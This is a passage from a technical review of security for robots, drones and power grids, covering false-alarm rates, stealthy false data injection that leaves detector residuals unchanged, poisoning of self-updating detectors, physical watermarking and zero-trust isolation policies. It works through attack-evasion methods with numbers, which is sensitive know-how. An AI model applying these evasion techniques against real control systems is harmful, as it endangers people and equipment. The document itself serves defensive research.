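Defenders can reduce false alarms by responding only after several alarms in a row. With 50 checks a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 230 days if errors were independent, and waiting for the third alarm would delay the response by only a few hundredths of a second. But errors on a robot are rarely independent. A rough patch of floor disturbs many readings in succession, and the recoated floor disturbs all of them, so both would still cause false alarms.

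Combining two detectors that monitor different data can also reduce false alarms. Suppose each has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the system raises an alarm only when both detect an attack. If their errors are independent, a million windows with 100 attacks produce about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Precision rises from about 1% for a single detector to almost 50%. However, the system would miss attacks that affect only one kind of data, such as a false satellite signal that leaves the network traffic unchanged.

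Combined detectors can also share mistakes. When Ozbek and colleagues combined the three sources of computer and network data, the result usually depended even more on the recording than any single source did. Adding physical data reduced this dependence and separated attacks from normal operation better, but this four-source detector stayed in alarm more than 90% of the time.

People can dismiss alarms that have an obvious explanation, such as a newly coated floor. But at 180 alarms an hour, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need six hours to clear one hour's alarms from a single robot. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* warns that operators who face constant false alerts may start to ignore the detector or switch it off. Human review is therefore practical only when software has already cut the alarms to a handful and the decision can wait minutes.

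Rules taken from the machine's specification avoid several of these problems because they need no attack examples. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) lists a drone's operating states and the events that may move it from one to another. An idle drone must be armed before it can take off, so a takeoff command that arrives while it is idle breaks the rules, even if the attack is new. A similar list of permitted command codes would have caught the unfamiliar codes in the gas pipeline data.

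Such rules raise false alarms mainly when the specification is incomplete or out of date, and an engineer can find and correct those faults. The rules can't detect a false position that is physically possible, or a valid command sent for a bad reason. Tufekci and Tunc therefore pair the state table with a neural network that examines sequences of sensor readings and commands on the drone's own computer. They report 98% accuracy against false satellite signals, intercepted communications, replayed messages and floods. That figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If the detector ran 50 checks a second during normal operation and wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would raise 3,600 false alarms an hour.

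## Can an attacker who knows the detector go unnoticed?

Most tests of detectors use attacks that were not designed to evade them. An attacker who knows a detector's settings can choose false readings that never trigger it.

### Staying below the threshold

The warehouse robot's CUSUM detector subtracts an allowance of 5 centimetres from each residual, so an attacker who holds every residual at that size never triggers the detector. But each update moves the estimate by a fifth of the residual, or 1 centimetre. At ten updates a second, the estimate is 6 metres wrong after a minute. If the robot has 80 centimetres free beside it, it could hit the racks in about 8 seconds.

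To keep the estimate moving, the attacker has to increase the error in the readings by 1 centimetre each time, because the estimate would catch up with a constant 5-centimetre error and stop. With the growing error, the residual rises towards 5 centimetres but never passes it. The attacker needs to know the estimator's correction and the detector's allowance, but doesn't need to see the robot's estimate. Sensor noise can push some residuals over the allowance, so a cautious attacker would increase the error more slowly.

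### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found an attack that doesn't need to hide below a threshold. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from many meters and looks for bad readings by checking whether the meters agree. Its simplified, linear model is

z = Hx + e

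Here z is the list of m measurements, x is the list of n quantities to estimate, and e is the list of the meters' errors. H is a table with a row for each measurement and a column for each quantity. Each entry is how much that measurement changes per unit change in that quantity.

The same model fits two warehouse robots, A and B, parked in one aisle. The system measures A's position, B's position and the gap between them (B's position minus A's), so m is 3 and n is 2. The rows of H, in the same order, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

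The estimator chooses the x that best fits the measurements:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The detector raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose the attacker wants to add an error c to the estimate. The attacker adds a = Hc to the measurements. Because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW multiplied by Hc is just c, the estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

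(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is exactly the old residual, so if the genuine readings raised no alarm, the false ones won't either, however large c is.

To make A appear 50 centimetres further along the aisle, the attacker chooses c = (0.5, 0), which gives a = (0.5, 0, −0.5). If the true readings are 5, 8 and 3 metres, the false ones are 5.5, 8 and 2.5, which still agree perfectly. The attacker has to control both A's position reading and the gap reading, because those entries of a aren't zero. An attacker who controls only A's position reading would produce 5.5, 8 and 3, which don't agree.

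In general, an attacker who controls more than m − n measurements can always find such an attack. In the aisle, that means any two of the three readings. An attacker who can choose which meters to control may need far fewer. In all five test grids that Liu and colleagues simulated, 4 meters were enough to introduce some hidden error, because each quantity affects only nearby meters. In the largest grid, with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed at most 27 to put a chosen error into any single quantity. An attacker with a random set of meters would need many more. In that grid, controlling 30% of the meters gave about a 60% chance of finding at least one hidden attack.

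The attacker also needs to know H, which depends on how the grid's lines are connected and changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Liu and colleagues considered that information hard to get, but *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) builds the attack from an estimate based on measurement data instead of H itself.

Real power grids are nonlinear, and *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual detectors can also fail with the full nonlinear model. Xiao and Weng generated false measurements that still satisfied the physical relations between meter readings, so the detector had no inconsistency to find.

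When a robot is moving, its estimator also compares each position reading with a prediction, so a sudden 50-centimetre shift creates a residual even if all the position sensors agree. But the warehouse robot's prediction comes from its wheel encoders. If an attacker adds half a metre per second to the wheel-speed readings and shifts the position readings forward by a matching further 5 centimetres each cycle, the residual doesn't change. After a minute the position estimate is off by 30 metres, with the error growing five times as fast as in the threshold attack.

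*Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) applies this kind of attack to a mobile robot that follows a path. If an attacker mirrors both the steering commands and the position readings, the robot turns right when the controller commands a left turn, but the controller receives readings that show a left turn.

### Drones and rovers

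In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) tested threshold attacks on a real drone and rover. Two detectors compared each vehicle's behaviour with a model's predictions. The attacker had malicious software on the vehicle and could learn the detectors' limits by observing five to seven missions.

The drone strayed 8 to 11 metres on 50-metre flights without an alarm, and the rover 9 to 11 metres on 36-metre drives. In simulation, a drone strayed more than 100 metres over 5 kilometres. These detectors had very loose limits, and one allowed the drone's heading errors to add up to 60 degrees over two seconds. When Dash and colleagues simulated another drone's limit of 5.6 degrees over 1.8 seconds, the deviation on a 50-metre flight fell to 4 metres. Limits that tight can cause false alarms when wind or sensor noise disturbs the drone.

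The detectors were also weak when the drone switched from flying to landing. The model predicted this change poorly, so the detectors needed wide limits to avoid false alarms, and attackers could hide larger false values within those limits. In simulation, this was enough to crash the drone. Dash and colleagues suggested separate limits for each stage of flight. Dash, Li and colleagues later presented *PID-Piper*, a defence that limits hidden attacks and helps vehicles recover from obvious ones. It raised no false alarms in their tests and added about 7% to the processor's load.

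### Learned detectors

An attacker can also train software to deceive a neural detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on an autoencoder, which raises an alarm when it cannot rebuild a set of readings accurately. On data from the WADI water testbed, the autoencoder normally flagged 68% of the moments under attack, but it flagged 12% when the attacker knew the detector and could alter just 4 of the 82 sensors.

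A second attacker knew only that the plant used some kind of neural detector, and trained a separate autoencoder on normal readings to make suspicious readings look normal. With control of every sensor, the attacker reduced the detection rate to 31%. The method also worked on two other types of neural detector. It took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, so it could keep up with the warehouse robot's 100-millisecond cycle. In a live test at the plant, the detector caught four of five manipulations when the attacker didn't hide them, but none when they were hidden.

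Replaying old readings required more control in one of the two datasets, a simulated water network. The attacker had to replay about 40 of the 43 readings there to escape notice, because replayed values contradicted the live ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. Their results on the other dataset, WADI, don't fully support this, because replaying readings from as few as three well-chosen sensors lowered the detection rate.

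Some defenders check for the small, characteristic noise of each sensor. A summary on the research portal CPS-VO describes a detector that learned these patterns at two water testbeds and identified many sensors with over 90% accuracy. The detector also caught attacks designed to raise no alarm in statistical detectors. An attacker who adds a slow drift to genuine readings would be harder to catch, because the readings would still contain the sensor's own noise.

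### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Some detectors keep learning while in use. *A Stream Learning Approach for Real-Time Identification of False Data Injection Attacks* (2022) proposes one for power grids. An attacker can use this learning to change what the detector accepts.

Suppose the warehouse robot resets its CUSUM allowance every night to 1.25 times the day's average residual. Residuals normally average 4 centimetres, so the allowance is usually 5. An attacker sends false readings that make the residual alternate between 5 centimetres in one direction and 5 in the other. The estimate wobbles by only a centimetre and the alarm doesn't sound, but the day's average rises to 5 centimetres and the next allowance to 6.25. If the attacker uses the full allowance every day, the allowance reaches 15 centimetres after five nights. The attacker can then push the estimate in one direction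 at 3 centimetres per update, three times as fast as before.

Each night's change is small, so a check that compares the new detector only with the previous day's would probably accept it. The owner can instead keep the original detector as a reference and require an engineer's approval for any allowance above, say, 7 centimetres. This would limit the hidden drift to 1.4 centimetres per update, but after a genuine change it would cause more false alarms until the engineer approved a new limit. Training only on readings that another sensor has confirmed would be safer still, but the robot would learn more slowly.

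### Limiting unnoticed harm

Detection rate is not a useful measure of these attacks, because they are designed to keep it at zero. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) instead measures how far an undetected attacker can push the system in a given time, and compares this with the average time between false alarms. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and adapts whenever the defender changes them.

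Against the warehouse robot's CUSUM detector, the best attack starts with a residual of 55 centimetres. This raises the sum to the 50-centimetre threshold without exceeding it, and immediately moves the estimate 11 centimetres. The attacker then has to return to 5-centimetre residuals, and the error after a minute is 6.1 metres. A detector that checks each residual separately against a 10-centimetre threshold would allow an error of 12 metres in the same time.

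Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage for CUSUM in a water treatment testbed, in traffic from a working US water utility and in a simulated power grid. In the testbed, hidden attackers tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a falsely low water level. The average attack lasted 40 minutes. CUSUM could prevent a spill at a setting that raised a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

A more accurate model also slowed the attacker. When the attacker targeted the water's acidity, the best model delayed levels that damage equipment for more than five minutes, compared with less than three for two others. None could prevent those levels indefinitely. A tighter allowance also slows the warehouse robot's drift but doesn't stop it. The occasional verified readings that Jovanov and Pajic propose can limit the total error.

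The effect of a hidden attack also depends on the controller. An integral controller adds up past errors and corrects for them. In the simulated grid, it eventually cancelled the effect of a hidden attack on the equipment that carries out commands, though the grid's frequency could still deviate sharply at first. It didn't help against false sensor readings, because it was correcting the wrong value. Several integral controllers working in parallel can also make a grid unstable.

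Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that the detector cannot limit the effects of some attacks. An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly the readings the model predicts while moving the machine anywhere.

### A secret signal in the commands

A defender can make old readings useless by adding small, random changes to the commands. The sensors should then show the machine responding to those particular changes. This is called physical watermarking. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, trace it to work by Mo and Sinopoli in 2009. The command becomes

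u = u* + Δu

where u* is the command the controller would normally send and Δu is the secret change. The TurtleBot watermark changed when commands arrived, whereas this one changes the movement itself.

Suppose the warehouse robot varies its speed at random, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres per second, which changes the distance it moves in each cycle by about 5 millimetres. If the sensors measure each movement with 1 centimetre of noise, the detector has to compare the measured movements with the secret speed changes over many cycles. After about 80 cycles, or 8 seconds, a genuine match stands four standard deviations above the typical result for replayed readings. Doubling the speed variation shortens this to about 3 seconds but makes the robot's motion rougher.

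Control engineers often measure this loss with a score that combines squared deviations from the target with control effort, where higher is worse. In a simulated system of four water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues exposed a replay attack with a watermark that raised this score by 30%. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) reports a similar increase, from 0.79 to 1.04, for a watermark of ordinary random changes. A watermark of small delays raised the score only to 0.87 and detected the attack sooner. However, extra delay is risky in a fast loop already close to its stability limit.

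Designers can choose the watermark that gives the most detection for a given loss, as Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015) did in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*. Recent work extends the method to other systems. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) designs the watermark, controller and state estimator together for nonlinear machines. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) takes a first step towards watermarks for risk-averse controllers.

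Wind can also disturb the match between commands and movement. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of autonomous vehicles in which a well-designed test could distinguish wind from a sensor attack, but a poorly designed one could not.

A watermark works only if the attacker can't read it. Encryption can hide it, but signatures alone leave the commands readable. The need for encryption conflicts with CISA's advice to put signatures ahead of encryption in industrial equipment. An attacker may also be able to predict the watermark if it comes from a weak random number generator.

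Even a secret watermark gives little protection against an attacker who adds false data to genuine readings. If the attacker shifts the warehouse robot's position readings by 1 centimetre more each cycle, the readings still contain the robot's response to the watermark.

### Changing the system

The defender can also change the system so that the attacker's model goes out of date. Weerakkody and colleagues describe an added device whose response to the machine's state changes on a secret schedule. An attacker who falsifies the main sensors must also predict this device's readings. In their simulation, an attacker who knew the schedule could cause large deviations without an alarm, but one who knew only the general pattern of the changes was detected even with a much smaller attack.

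If the machine doesn't use the added device for steering, control performance need not suffer, but the owner has to buy and maintain the extra hardware. The machine itself can instead switch between operating modes, but then it probably won't always use the best one. The changes also have to come faster than an attacker can learn them, because data-driven attacks can rebuild an outdated model from new measurements.

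A robot can sometimes protect itself by choosing a suitable path. *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks* (2019) identifies the movements that rule out hidden attacks on a robot that uses satellite positioning and the strength of a radio signal. In one case, the robot must drive straight ahead at full speed throughout, which is impractical in a warehouse.

### Protecting the right measurements

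Zero trust can prevent some hidden attacks by limiting which measurements an attacker can alter. In the aisle with robots A and B, authenticating the readings of B's position and the gap means the attacker can alter only the reading of A's position. No attack of the form a = Hc is then possible, because the two protected readings determine both positions.

The attacker can still introduce errors small enough for the detector to tolerate. If the three sensors are equally accurate and the residual's threshold is 10 centimetres, a false reading can shift A's estimated position undetected by at most about 12 centimetres, ignoring noise. An attacker who also controlled the gap reading could shift the estimate by any amount undetected.

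To rule out every a = Hc attack, the operator must protect meters whose readings alone determine all the quantities. The largest grid in Liu and colleagues' tests has 300 quantities, so the operator would need to protect at least 300 well-chosen meters. Protecting fewer could still force the attacker to compromise more meters or choose a less useful target.

Authenticating the warehouse robot's wheel speeds prevents the attack in which false wheel and position readings agree. An attacker who can falsify the position readings can still create the slow drift of 1 centimetre per update, because wheel encoders measure movement, not the robot's location. Authenticating the position readings stops an attacker on the network from creating that drift. This adds little delay to control if the computer has spare capacity, since the measured delay from DDS-Security was well under a millisecond.

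Authentication doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the laser scanner itself, so the robot also needs another source of position that the same attacker cannot easily influence, such as a camera that reads floor markers. If the camera is slow or imprecise, the owner can use it only to check the position estimate, so that its noise doesn't affect the steering.

The check also has to run outside the robot's main computer, in case an attacker takes that over.

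## What should the system cut off after an alarm?

An alarm from the warehouse robot's detector affects how the robot moves only when another part of the system acts on it. In a zero trust design, acting on it usually means withdrawing some of the suspicious device's access, but the robot may need that device to steer.

### From an alarm to a restriction

The detector sends its alarm to the policy decision point, which combines it with other evidence, such as a failed attestation, into a trust score for the device. The decision point compares the score with preset thresholds and chooses a restriction. The policy enforcement point then applies it, for example by discarding the device's messages.

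The trust score can be an estimate of the probability that the device is compromised. Lotto and colleagues use such estimates in a simulated power grid, where a check produces an alert 90% of the time if the device is compromised and 5% of the time if it is healthy. By Bayes' rule, each alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 18 (90/5), and each check without an alert divides them by 9.5 (95/10).

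Suppose the computer that sends the warehouse robot's velocity commands starts with a 1% chance of being compromised. One alert raises this to 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%. Lotto and colleagues set thresholds of 20% for restricting commands and 95% for emergencies. With these thresholds, the robot would limit the computer's commands after the second alert and could cut it off after the third. A recovery threshold of 15% keeps the restriction from repeatedly switching on and off. If the check after the second alert produces no new alert, the probability falls to 26% and the restriction stays. After another check without an alert, the probability is below 4% and the computer can regain its access.

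This calculation assumes the alerts are independent, but on a robot they often aren't. One rough patch of floor could trigger three false alerts, which would raise the estimate to 98% just as three real ones would.

### Why blocking can make things worse

Refusing a suspicious message may deprive a robot of a measurement or command that keeps it on course. Refusing access when in doubt is safer in an office, where it usually just makes an employee wait.

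The two robots parked in one aisle are at 5 metres (A) and 8 metres (B). If an attacker changes only A's position reading, to 5.5 metres, the alarm goes off because the reading no longer agrees with B's position and the 3-metre gap. If the sensors are equally accurate, each of the three residuals is 17 centimetres, so the data don't show which reading is false.

| Reading the system cuts off | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Alarm |
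|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.33 m | 8.17 m | Continues |
| A's position (the false one) | 5.00 m | 8.00 m | Stops |
| B's position | 5.50 m | 8.50 m | Stops |
| The gap | 5.50 m | 8.00 m | Stops |

Cutting off the wrong sensor increases the largest error from 33 to 50 centimetres. It also silences the alarm, because the two remaining readings are just enough to calculate two positions and leave nothing to check them against. Cutting off the right sensor gives correct estimates but also leaves no spare reading, so the detector could not notice a second attack.

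A moving robot also loses accuracy. If the warehouse robot stops using its laser position readings, a 1% error in its wheel speed makes its position estimate wrong by 30 centimetres after half a minute, which is the full clearance it should keep from a rack.

Blocking commands stops the warehouse robot within half a second plus its braking time, which is usually acceptable. Other machines need continuous corrections. *Stability-aware evaluation of Zero Trust enforcement semantics* (Abroshan and Barrere, 2026) compares two responses to an outage of the policy decision point in a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) whose frequency control depends on messages. The first, "fail-closed", blocks all control commands until the decision point returns. The second keeps allowing corrections up to a fixed size.

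In the worst case Abroshan and Barrere tested, failing closed increased the peak frequency deviation by up to 66.8% and the total error over time, measured as the integral of its absolute size, by 71.4%. They attribute this partly to delay but also to the temporary loss of the feedback that stabilises the grid. These worst-case figures come from one simulated system, so they show that the choice can matter but not how much it usually does.

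CISA's zero trust guidance for industrial equipment similarly warns that aggressive isolation can itself lead to safety incidents. It advises security teams to agree with operators beforehand which functions can continue under isolation, and for how long. The plan should also name the people authorised to disconnect equipment. If an intruder reaches a safety network, CISA suggests shutting the plant down, because losing money is better than losing the protection. If the intruder is on a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may be able to keep running.

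### Automatic isolation of three robots

Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones with rules for each, so that one compromised device cannot reach the rest. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network*, Raval, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a version that moves devices between zones automatically. Their network at Texas A&M University had three TurtleBots and a desktop computer as the controller. A Gatekeeper, a commercial device made by ColorTokens, filtered the traffic.

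Each device had one tag for its job and another for whether it was infected. Healthy robots could exchange messages with each other and the controller. A robot tagged as infected moved to a quarantine zone, where the rules blocked all traffic to and from it. A script on the controller read the tags every five minutes and sent any changes to ColorTokens' cloud service, which updated the Gatekeeper without human approval.

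Raval and colleagues marked all three robots as infected. The controller then sent 17 ping messages to one of them, and all 17 were lost. An attempt to log in to the robot remotely also failed. When the team cleared the infection tag, normal communication returned without a restart.

The test shows that a tag can trigger isolation and that clearing the tag can reverse it. The team set the tags itself and left out the detector, so the test doesn't show that the system would recognise an infected robot. Raval and colleagues report that healthy devices kept working, but every robot was in quarantine, so the controller was the only device that could demonstrate this. One author works for ColorTokens, which supplied the equipment and helped fund the work.

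The default five-minute cycle is also long for a robot. If a detector marked the warehouse robot just after the script read the tags, the robot could travel 300 metres before the next reading. The owner can choose a shorter cycle, but the paper doesn't report how quickly isolation would then happen.

The team didn't measure how the robots moved, and blocking a robot's network traffic gives only limited control over its movement. If the robot received its velocity commands over Wi-Fi, it would stop when they ceased. But if a malicious program on the robot's own computer produced the commands, they would never pass through the Gatekeeper, and the robot could keep driving. Isolating the robot would protect the other robots but not someone standing in the aisle, and it would also block a stop command from the controller.

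The US Defense Logistics Agency has so far used only fixed zones. Humphrey reports that these zones confined an intruder to a non-critical part of the network without disrupting operations. Engineers can test fixed rules against normal work before switching them on, whereas an automatic response may apply a combination of restrictions for the first time during an attack.

### Separating sight, influence and action

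Feng and Hu (2023), in *Cyber-physical zero trust architecture for industrial cyber-physical systems*, proposed a way to include the machine's physics in access decisions. Their trust score for each component reflects how a compromise there could affect the physical process, and an optimiser uses physical models and data to choose the access policy. In simulation, the design raised the probability of detecting false data injection by more than 31% compared with standard zero trust. However, the standard version was a weak baseline because it had no rules for detecting attacks that cross from the network into the physical process.

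Lotto and colleagues argue that Feng and Hu use physics mainly to decide how dangerous a compromised component is, and not what harm the restriction might do. Their own design, Safety-Aware Zero Trust, considers both. It also splits a device's access into three permissions:

- whether people and programs may see its data
- how much its data may influence automatic decisions
- what it may change or move

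A supervisor could then still view a suspicious scanner's readings while the state estimator ignored them. The Telemetry Broker controls the first two permissions, and a separate enforcement point controls commands. Both are needed because blocking a device's commands doesn't contain it if a controller still acts on its false readings.

The three permissions combine into five modes.

| Mode | What the device may do | Who may see its data | Influence of its data |
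|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the policy allows | All authorised users | Normal |
| Guarded | Limited actions, for example in size or rate | Authorised users | Reduced, or subject to extra checks |
| Observation-only | No remote actions | Those who monitor or diagnose the fault | Little or none |
| Safe-local | Predefined local protection only | Those who need it in the degraded state | Local safety and recovery only |
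| Isolated | Nothing, except protected recovery steps | Nobody, except through a protected recovery channel | None |

Lotto and colleagues stress that these modes are not ordered from dangerous to safe. The warehouse robot's estimator shows why a middle setting may not be enough. In their grid, Guarded mode cuts a measurement's weight to 35% of normal, which would reduce the robot's correction from 0.2 of the residual to 0.07. If an attacker shifts the position readings by a metre, the estimate is then off by 30 centimetres after half a second, instead of 67. But after three seconds it is off by 89 centimetres and still approaching a metre. Guarded mode gives the system time for another response, but makes it slower to correct ordinary wheel errors.

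### Choosing the restriction

A second component, the Safety Engine, chooses a mode for each device. It lists the combinations of modes that it can apply in time, then removes any that break a hard condition, such as keeping enough sensors to estimate the machine's position. It has to check whole combinations because the machine may be able to lose either of two sensors safely, but not both.

Among the remaining combinations σ, it chooses the one with the lowest total

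λ₁·R_cyber(σ) + λ₂·C_operation(σ) + λ₃·R_response(σ) + λ₄·C_switching(σ)

R_cyber is the risk from whatever the attacker could still do. C_operation is the loss of normal performance, such as slower work. R_response is the physical harm the restriction itself may cause. C_switching is a penalty for changing modes, which discourages the system from changing too often. The owner sets the weights λ.

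The third term is the new one. The engine predicts the physical harm with the restriction and with a fixed reference response, such as leaving everything as it is, and assumes in both cases that the attacker does nothing more. Then

R_response = expected value of max(0, harm with restriction − harm with reference)

The maximum means that this term counts only added harm. The benefit of stopping the attacker already appears in R_cyber.

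Suppose the engine flags a ground station that steers a machine as suspect, and all the weights are 1. Leaving the station alone carries a penalty of 6, all from cyber risk. Guarded mode carries penalties of 2 for cyber risk, 1 for lost performance and 0.5 for switching, a total of 3.5. Isolation removes the cyber risk but carries penalties of 2 for lost performance and 0.5 for switching, a total of 2.5. If the machine is a warehouse cart, the engine isolates the station and the cart stops. If it is a drone with no other source of steering, isolation would break the hard condition that the drone must stay under control, so the engine chooses Guarded mode.

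If no combination meets the hard conditions, the engine uses the owner's predefined fallback. Restoring a device's access is a new decision, which may require a fresh attestation, a device test and a minimum waiting time.

### What the grid simulation found

Lotto and colleagues tested the design on the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard model of a small power grid, with six generators and 55 measurements. The estimator calculates 29 quantities from those measurements. Each run began with five compromised measurement devices, and the compromise could spread to devices that communicated with them. The attacker injected false data of the form Hc, but could alter only the measurements from compromised devices.

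The first test compared no restrictions, full isolation of suspicious devices, and graduated limits. An attack counted as successful if it passed the residual check and kept at least 5% of its intended effect on the estimate.

| Measure | No restrictions | Full isolation | Graduated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of devices compromised | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Successful unnoticed attacks | 69.9% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
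| Measurements still visible | 100% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Loss of precision (1 is none) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Full isolation and graduated limits both stopped most of the attacks, but full isolation did slightly better on everything except visibility. Graduated limits kept an average of only 0.25 more of the 55 measurements visible. An extra reading could help an operator who needed it, but nobody in the simulation used it. The precision scores look alarming partly because any round in which the remaining measurements couldn't determine the grid's state was scored 100. Such rounds made up at most about 3% of the total.

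The second test added restrictions on commands to the generators. The simulation included 8,000 decisions at each of three levels of demand. With the restrictions, the number of decisions that led to a state that broke a hard condition rose with demand, from 15 to 18 to 23. When the same commands were carried out without restrictions, none did. At the highest demand, the failures were surpluses of power that the grid could not remove, and each involved a generator that was holding its old output and rejecting remote commands.

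This is direct evidence that a defence can cause harm, although at most 0.3% of decisions were affected. The comparison measures only the harm from restricting generators. It assumes that unrestricted generators receive legitimate commands, so it doesn't show that leaving them unrestricted would be safer during an attack.

The Safety Engine also failed to prevent this harm. Lotto and colleagues ran it with and without the term for harm caused by restrictions, and it made the same choice in all 24,000 cases. It predicted no added harm for any option it chose. The engine works from forecast demand, and the failures probably appeared only when actual demand differed from the forecast.

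A third test added a prediction of how the grid's frequency would behave over the next five seconds. This changed the engine's choice in 92 of 8,000 cases. The new choice put less stress on the grid in 40 of them, more in 49 and the same in 3, so the prediction brought no clear benefit.

Delay had a more consistent effect. Lotto and colleagues increased the time before authorised commands became active from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in Guarded mode, without changing the commands. The average peak frequency deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.042 hertz, both far below the model's limit of 1.5 hertz. The average time to settle tripled to 0.23 seconds. When the engine took the longer delays into account, it changed 79 of 8,000 choices, most often from Guarded to Full, because a late partial correction could be worse than a late full one.

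### How far this applies to robots

The grid's estimator uses the same equations as the estimators on the two parked robots, so cutting off too many sensors is a danger for both. The grid's percentages don't carry over to robots, though, because the grid has 26 more measurements than quantities to estimate, while a robot may have only one independent check on its position. Other generators can often compensate when one stops responding, but a robot has only one set of wheels or rotors.

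Safe-local mode also needs to work differently for robots. In the simulation, it holds a generator's last output, but a warehouse robot that held its last velocity command would keep driving towards the rack at 1 metre per second. The robot needs to stop instead, and a drone needs to hover or land.

The simulation also restarted the frequency model from zero deviation at each decision, so it couldn't show whether a series of restrictions would make the grid unstable. This omission matters a lot for a robot whose estimator and controller carry errors from one cycle to the next.

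The separation of permissions is easier to transfer, because it depends on what each message does and not on the type of machine. On the warehouse robot, it could lead to responses like these:

| Alarm | Withdraw at once | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A tablet publishes velocity commands | All of the tablet's access to robots | The robot's normal operation |
| The fleet server sends unusual goals | Its authority to set new goals | Status reports and the emergency stop |
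| Laser positions disagree with the wheels | High speed, and the laser's influence on the position estimate | Raw scans for the supervisor, and obstacle stops |
| The robot's computer runs an unknown program | Its authority over the wheels and its access to other robots | A separate emergency stop and a protected repair channel |

The tablet is easy to cut off because the robot doesn't need it to drive. In the third case, a spoofed laser might also miss an obstacle, so the robot should stop when a scan shows an obstacle but should not rely on a scan that shows a clear path. In the last case, the component that cuts off the computer has to sit next to the motors, where the computer cannot bypass it.

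### Who decides

Raval and colleagues removed human approval to save time. In contrast, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them," and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

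The document covers AI in industrial equipment generally, but its advice applies to a learned detector that can block a robot's commands, because such a detector influences control. The agencies want every such system to be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. That includes thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and a plan for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other sensors, because people who rely on automation can lose the skills they need when it fails.

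Requiring human approval delays the response. If a supervisor takes 30 seconds to assess an alarm, the warehouse robot travels 30 metres in that time. Software could instead apply a mild, reversible restriction at once and leave the more drastic decision to a person. For example, if the robot slowed to 0.2 metres per second as soon as the alarm sounded, it would travel only 6 metres while the supervisor decided whether to isolate it. An emergency stop near a person should never wait for approval.

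This fits the agencies' advice to use safety thresholds and other sensors to create points where people can intervene. Slowing down works less well for a drone, because the supervisor has only as much time as the battery and the remaining reliable sensors allow.

### Making the defence stop the machine

If every alarm causes the system to isolate the robot, an attacker may be able to stop it just by setting off alarms, without defeating its defences.

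Such a policy can cause a lot of downtime even without an attacker. At ten checks a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the warehouse robot's detector raises a false alarm every 100 seconds of driving on average. If each alarm stops the robot for five minutes, it works for only 100 of every 400 seconds, or a quarter of the time. The AI principles include unnecessary downtime among the risks of mistaken alarms, along with distracted operators who then make further errors.

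An attacker can use the alarm to keep the robot almost stationary. A single false laser reading that is off by more than 10 centimetres triggers the simple detector, so the attacker only needs to produce one each time the robot restarts. This is much easier than steering the robot without triggering an alarm. A more sensitive detector makes undetected steering harder, but it also makes this attack easier.

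If the system instead responds to an alarm by first halving the robot's speed for five seconds, false alarms at the same rate reduce its work by only 2% to 3%. An attacker would have to trigger an alarm at least every five seconds to keep the robot at half speed. The system could still isolate the robot if the alarms persisted, so a determined attacker could still stop it. But someone who has to point a laser at a robot continuously is easier to find than someone who does so for a tenth of a second every five minutes. The drawback is that during a real attack the robot also keeps moving for a few more seconds, at reduced speed, which is acceptable only if it can stop for obstacles without the suspicious data.

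An attacker can also get a healthy robot isolated by flooding the network with messages that carry its address, since a traffic detector may attribute the flood to that robot. The policy decision point can reduce this risk by counting messages against a robot only if they carry its valid authentication code. Unauthenticated messages should still raise an alarm, but the system should respond by blocking their actual source.

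Fleets need a further limit, because one software update that changes normal traffic could trigger alarms on every robot and quarantine the whole fleet within one cycle. The owner could require a person's approval before the system isolates more than, say, two robots at once, but this would slow the response to an infection that can spread from robot to robot, as UniPwn can. A compromise is to cut communication between robots automatically but leave their links to the controller open.

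An attacker can also target the isolation system. In the experiment by Raval and colleagues, the infection tags were in a file on the controller, and the script applied any change to them. An intruder who could edit that file could disconnect all three robots or release an infected one from quarantine. Permission to change a tag therefore needs at least as much protection as permission to drive a robot.

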